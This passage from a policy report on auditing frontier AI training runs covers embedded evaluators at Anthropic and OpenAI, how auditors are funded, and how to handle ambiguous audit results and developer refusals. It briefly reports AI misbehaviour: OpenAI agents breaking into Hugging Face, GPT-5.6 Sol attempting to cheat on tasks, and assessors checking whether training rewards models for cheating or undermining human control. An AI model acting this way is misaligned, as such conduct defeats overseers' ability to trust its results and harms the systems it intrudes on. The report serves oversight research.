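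By then, METR had spent most of an eleven-week assessment inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment, held around fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training compute. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

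Even so, the access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic publicly reported in August that the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private report as less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. An auditor comparing a developer's sworn statement with its internal records would look for differences of this kind.

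### OpenAI's four assessors

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with its internal systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, and two of the assessors published their own accounts:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Training evidence it can use | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
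| Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | Whether training rewards models for undermining human control, among other questions | Selected checkpoints, relevant data and records of changes to training | Restricted contact with staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and rollouts from that run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training and test runs | No publishing of results about internal-only models |
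| Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The models' internals | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR's assessment is the closest of the four to the audit this report describes. METR can choose its own priorities within the run and could probably find rollouts in which cheating earned a reward. But the listed access doesn't include grader inputs, so METR might not be able to confirm what the graders received. It also has no approved plan to compare the run with.

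Interviews are more restricted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

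One critic told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. This access may be enough for a study of how models behave. Its limits would seriously weaken an audit for concealment, because an engineer who wanted to reveal the example's second model couldn't speak to an assessor without the employer knowing.

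Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually open account of the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An audit law could likewise require auditors to publish their access requests and any refusals, and to send the complete report to a safety committee of the board.

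### Inspector, licensed auditor or embedded evaluator

| | Government inspector | Licensed private auditor | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Public pay makes experts hard to hire | Can hire specialists and compare several developers | Learns one company's systems in detail |
| Independence | The developer can't dismiss the inspector, but politicians may interfere | Depends on who appoints and pays the auditor | Stays at the company's invitation |
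| Cost | Falls on taxpayers, or on developers through a levy | Usually falls on the developer | Currently falls on donors, with free computing from the developer |
| Confidentiality | Officials can face prosecution for leaks | Contracts and the threat of losing the licence, though the firm may also work for rivals | The company supplies the equipment and reviews the report |

All three groups are short of skilled people. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. For the example run, the audit team would need biologists and people who understand data filtering, reinforcement learning environments and cluster scheduling.

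Embedded evaluators can gain this knowledge fastest and are present while the evidence is fresh. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that some serious problems arise long before the final checkpoint. But Chiodo warns that evaluators who drink with the staff on Fridays will find it harder to criticise them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given. This last point makes embedded evaluators unlike bank supervisors, whom a bank can't dismiss, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the two.

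Government inspectors, by contrast, have legal authority but may come under political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the federal centre for AI standards, supposedly an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that wanted a model for its armed forces might not want its inspectors to find a reason to delay it.

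A mixed arrangement looks best for a domestic regime. The regulator would appoint a licensed private team and place it inside the company from before the first training step until release. The team would report to the regulator, which would give it legal powers. The regulator, not the developer, could replace the auditors. Rotating some of the team between runs would reduce the social pressure on the auditors, but the team would lose some knowledge of the company's systems.

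### Who pays

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated, and Stan reports that it used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. METR's analysis used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether that model would overlook the behaviour of related models, though neither the free credits nor the choice of model shows that METR's findings were wrong. Repeating a sample of the analysis with another company's model would help to answer the sceptic's question.

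Refusing all help from the developer would be expensive for an auditor. METR, a well-funded non-profit, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Re-running 60 segments of the example's pretraining would cost $10 million, about a seventh of that, for one check on one model. Auditors will probably have to use computing that developers pay for. The developer could pay the regulator a fixed sum before the run begins, and the auditor could then decide how to spend it. If the developer paid each bill as it arrived, the developer could discourage the more expensive checks.

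Pollution auditing provides good evidence that how auditors are paid matters. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some plants instead received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would re-check some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

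### What to do with an ambiguous result

Many audits will produce results that fit both an honest run and a dishonest one. Suppose an auditor who expects one segment in 1,000 to be false re-runs one of the example's pretraining segments and gets a different checkpoint. Suppose also that a false segment always fails this test and an honest one fails 1.1 per cent of the time, the highest rate that Su and colleagues found for OVIG. The chance that this segment is false is then only about 8 per cent. A second failure on separate machines would raise it to 89 per cent, if false alarms on the two tests are independent. The second test costs about $170,000, a small expense compared with the harm of a wrong accusation.

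Even two failures wouldn't prove that anybody lied, since a faulty chip could have spoiled the original result. The auditor's response should therefore get stronger in stages:

1. **Ask for more records.** The developer stops all routine deletion and hands over specific files, such as the hardware logs for that segment, within two working days.
2. **Test the same claim another way.** A different team repeats the segment, searches the loaded batches or interviews the engineers who were on duty.
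3. **Hold the model back.** If the doubt concerns a material promise, the regulator delays release for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, and must give reasons to extend it. The developer can appeal.
4. **Refer the case.** If it looks as though somebody falsified records, the auditor passes the evidence to investigators who can compel testimony, and stops questioning the people involved.

The response should be proportionate to the doubt. An unexplained jump in the loss might need only the first stage. A missing day of batch logs justifies a hold, because nobody can confirm the biology exclusion without those logs. Holding a model back is much easier than recalling it after customers depend on it, although the EU's AI Act lets the Commission order a model's withdrawal. A law on approved plans would need to give the regulator a similar power that applies before release.

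The auditor also needs a way to report that a question is still open. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the length of software task the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR published both figures, said neither was robust, and based its conclusion about risk on other evidence. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, which is different from finding the conclusion false. For each claim in an approved plan, the auditor should be able to answer "confirmed", "contradicted" or "not established".

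### When a developer refuses

A refusal to hand over a record needs a separate rule, because otherwise a developer could make any bad result ambiguous by withholding the file that would settle it. The auditor's request should name the record and the claim it would test. The developer would then have a few days to produce the record, offer something equally informative, or identify the law that prevents disclosure. A judge or an independent panel could read the disputed material in private and decide whether the objection is sound.

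If a developer objects to a test without a sound reason, the claim being tested should count as unproven and the developer shouldn't be allowed to release the model. The regulator only has to find that the developer hasn't met a condition of its approval, not that it is guilty. If the objection is sound, for example because privacy law protects customers' conversations, the auditor should look for another test, such as a search program that returns only totals.

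The penalty for refusing must also be at least as large as the penalty for the worst thing the record could reveal. Otherwise, a developer that had trained on forbidden data would do better to refuse and pay the smaller fine. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, setting the same maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, giving the Commission misleading information and denying it access to a model.
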